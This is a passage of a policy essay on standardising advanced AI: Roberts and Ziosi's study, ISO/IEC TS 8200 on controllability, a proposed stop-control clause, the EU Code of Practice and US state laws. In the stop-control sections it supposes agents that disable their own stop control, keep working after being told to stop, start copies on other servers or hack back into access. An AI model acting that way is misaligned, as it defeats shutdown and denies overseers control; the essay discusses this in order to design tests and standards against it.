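Alignment combines this problem of measurement with disagreement about values, since somebody has to decide whose intentions count. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, examines how standards bodies handle that disagreement in advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as its case. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, chosen from people who write standards, people in rival organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and companies who have to use the standards.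 The mix mattered because, as one interviewee warned, some people who write standards see an ISO standard as the answer to every problem.

Most interviewees thought international standards could play some part. They said the standards bodies are well regarded by governments and industry, represent many countries and have produced influential standards. Standards bodies expect participants to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but several interviewees doubted that this works for fairness. One of SC 42's reports avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

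National laws also conflict. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring tool that selects half of male applicants may be discriminatory if it selects fewer than 40% of women. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a standard based on that rule. A committee can avoid the conflict by leaving out the number, but that leaves what fairness requires largely undefined.

Language models make the problem harder because they produce text. An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by counting who got an interview, but there is no similar count when a model writes references that describe women as helpful and men as brilliant. Roberts and Ziosi note that committees wrote many existing standards with the older kind of system in mind, and that developers update language models so often that a certificate may soon lose its value.

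The interviews also suggest that industry's dominance is uneven. Some large technology companies were very active, with staff reportedly spending up to 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggled to find five. But interviewees said that several developers of advanced models, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Language models work without an international standard, unlike internet companies' products, which need shared protocols. A committee drafting a clause on alignment may therefore have many corporate members but lack the engineers who train the most capable models.

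Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should write higher-level standards for established, "trailing-edge" problems, mostly about processes and management, rather than try to standardise the frontier. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed, "leading-edge" tests, which they could revise faster. A standard for an advanced model might require an evaluation whose content comes from a benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons, whereas a shipping container can be built and tested from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with SC 42, but the researchers found that links with the safety institutes appeared weak.

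They considered replacing the traditional bodies altogether with newer organisations, as the IETF largely did for the internet, but companies have less reason to cooperate on preventing harm to others than on making their networks connect. They also considered having the traditional bodies use their fast-track procedures more often, but these would still be slow by the standards of AI development, and less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the standards in their own interest.

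The proposed division of labour is sensible about speed, but it leaves a gap. If the standard requires "a suitable evaluation" and the consortium publishes a benchmark with no pass mark, a developer could run the benchmark, score badly and still conform. Someone has to specify which test applies, who may change it and what score is too low. Roberts and Ziosi also caution that fairness does not represent every issue in advanced AI. Requirements for a stop control should be easier to write than requirements for fairness, because checking whether an agent kept working after being told to stop does not require a theory of justice.

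### The stop requirement and ISO/IEC TS 8200

The published SC 42 document closest to that requirement is ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It is a Technical Specification, which, unlike a Technical Report, may contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes it as a basic framework. The project took 32 months, from August 2021 to April 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period.

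The document has a section headed "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", another on levels of controllability, and a chapter on checking whether control works. But the general requirements are short. In DIN's table of contents, they start on page 20, and the requirements for systems that keep learning start on page 21. The introduction to a late draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), describes the document as primarily "guidance". The original proposal, which BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* reproduces, included the phrase "behave as intended and within functional safety limits", which comes close to a definition of alignment. The 2023 introduction does not include that phrase.

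The definitions are the most useful part of the 2023 draft for someone writing requirements. The table compares them with the requirement that a person be able to stop the system and that the system then stop.

| Part of the requirement | Definition in the draft | What a drafter should add |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A "controller" is an authorised human "or another external agent" | A person can always take over from a software controller |
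| must be able to stop | A "control point" can be a function, a switch or a subsystem that receives signals | The model cannot disable, delay or alter the control |
| the system, | A complete system includes the equipment, programs, services and staff it needs to operate | Copies of the agent and programs it has started elsewhere also count |
| and it must then stop | A "safe state" neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control" | A time limit, and who decides which consequences are unwanted |

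Two details in the draft favour the person at the control. It counts uncertain states as unsafe, so a provider could not call the bed-management agent safely stopped if nobody knew whether it was still sending instructions. It also counts a state as unsafe if it leads to loss of control, even if nothing bad has happened yet. An agent that disabled its own stop control without alerting anyone would therefore be in an unsafe state immediately, although someone would still have to notice the change.

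The draft also distinguishes transferring control from using it. Handing the agent over to a nurse completes a transfer but doesn't stop anything the agent has started. A supplier could truthfully advertise a fast "transfer of control" while the agent's last ten instructions continued to move patients. The introduction adds that a transfer should ideally happen within "reasonable" time limits, which a contract would have to specify in seconds.

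For advanced agents, the most important addition is that the stop control should not depend on the model's cooperation. A committee could write:

> When an authorised person uses the stop control, the system shall, within five seconds and without relying on the model, cut off the agent's access to every tool and account, halt every copy and program it has started, and list the actions already under way. The assessor shall verify this using an agent instructed to keep working.

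The last sentence avoids much of the difficulty of measuring alignment. The assessor does not have to determine the model's goals, because the test assumes that the model aims to continue. The clause can still fail if an agent starts a program on another company's server, where the provider cannot halt it, or is skilled enough at hacking to regain access. Cutting off access would also not undo actions that had already affected outsiders, like those the model took in AISI's exercise.

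Other consensus projects deal with parts of the problem. According to Roberts and Ziosi, SC 42 is updating its terminology standard to cover advanced AI, and the IEEE project P3419 will set criteria for evaluating language models. In 2025, ETSI published TS 104 223, a specification on securing AI models and systems. It can help keep an attacker from taking over the hospital's agent, but a secure agent may still pursue the wrong goal. IEEE 7009, a fail-safe standard, is relevant to how an agent should shut down.

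### Rules written without consensus

The EU's AI Act already places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The thirteen experts who chaired the work produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments from about a thousand participants, held separate workshops with model providers and finished in July 2025, less than a year after the process began. Participants did not vote on the text, so a company could argue against a clause but could not form a blocking minority.

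The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A developer that signs it commits to:

- write a safety framework, with measurable tiers of risk and criteria for what it will accept
- assess certain dangers for each model, including loss of control, which covers people losing the ability to shut a model down
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model when it goes on the market
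- use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can find nobody qualified
- report serious incidents within fixed deadlines

The developer still chooses the level of risk it will accept, much as under ISO/IEC 42001, but here it has to justify the choice to a regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems.

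Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that refuses to sign still has the legal duties, but must show in its own way that it meets them.

The Code also partly fills a gap that Gardhouse and colleagues identify. Many AI agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so the Article 14 duty to provide a stop control doesn't apply to them. The Code covers the developer of a powerful model inside such an agent, but not a separate company that adds tools and sells the agent to a hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents leave model developers, system providers and deployers knowing even less about one another's work. The hospital may therefore have to ask its supplier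 for the stop test, and the supplier may have to ask the model's developer how the model reacts to being stopped.

In the United States, rules for the largest developers come from voluntary commitments and state laws. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. The description of state requirements below draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the text of California's SB 53.

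| Rule | What it requires of large developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors; minimum standards for internal controls to follow | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
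| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits start in 2028 |

The White House timetable requires companies to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A careful company could write its audit contract to include the standards once they exist. Otherwise its auditor may start by checking the company against its own rules. Even strict internal controls would not show whether a particular model stops.

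SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it doesn't name a standard that the company must follow. A developer could cite TS 8200 and explain which parts it uses. If it then ignored its published framework, California could seek a penalty, so a voluntary clause would gain some legal force once the developer chose to adopt it.

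The Illinois audits could go further because an outsider must conduct them every year, but they will be only as demanding as the criteria the auditors use. An agreed standard for stop controls would give auditors firmer criteria by 2028, and ISO needs about two years for a quick project.

State laws may not last either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. A developer that expects Congress to replace the state rules has less reason to prepare for them.

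### Standardising too early, or too late

One argument against an early standard is that models may change faster than a committee can write one. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues report continued for the 36 months an ISO project may take to reach approval, the length of task models could handle would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold. The trend may well end sooner, but a committee starting now would still have to write a test for models that nobody has seen. TS 8200 aged quickly because its drafters began before companies were selling agents that can write their own programs and send their own emails.

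An early standard could also give false assurance. Suppose a committee adopted today's best alignment benchmark, and a hospital stopped monitoring its bed-management agent because the model was certified. The hospital would be worse off than if it had no certificate and a nervous staff member kept watching the agent. The legal risk in the EU is greater still. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. A weak consensus standard could then replace a stronger text written by independent experts.

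But if standards bodies wait, developers will keep setting their own rules and can change them when they become inconvenient. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the third version of its safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about the company's internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility and points to sacrifices it has made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying a model's release. Even if both men are right about Anthropic's record, a hospital would still have no say in the next revision of its policy.

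Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly and across borders. She argues that the prerequisites for such standards do not exist yet, because outsiders do not know how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it, or how well those measures work. She wants independent investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can copy methods that work, scientists with no financial stake in the companies can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

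A committee could standardise the review of a developer's claim of low risk well before it can agree on a threshold for alignment. It could require the developer to state in advance which results would count against the claim, give an evaluator access to the underlying data, publish the evaluator's conclusions unedited, and describe anything it withheld. A dangerous model could satisfy all of these process requirements, but a developer could still clearly fail them, for example by vetoing an unfavourable review. The results would also give a later committee the evidence it needs to set a numerical threshold.

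The committee need not wait for that evidence before requiring the stop control, since assessors can already test it against an agent that resists. For less certain requirements, it could publish a Technical Specification with an early review date and make each certificate lapse when the developer releases a more capable model. It should also keep the word "aligned" off the certificate until there is a test that a misaligned model would fail.
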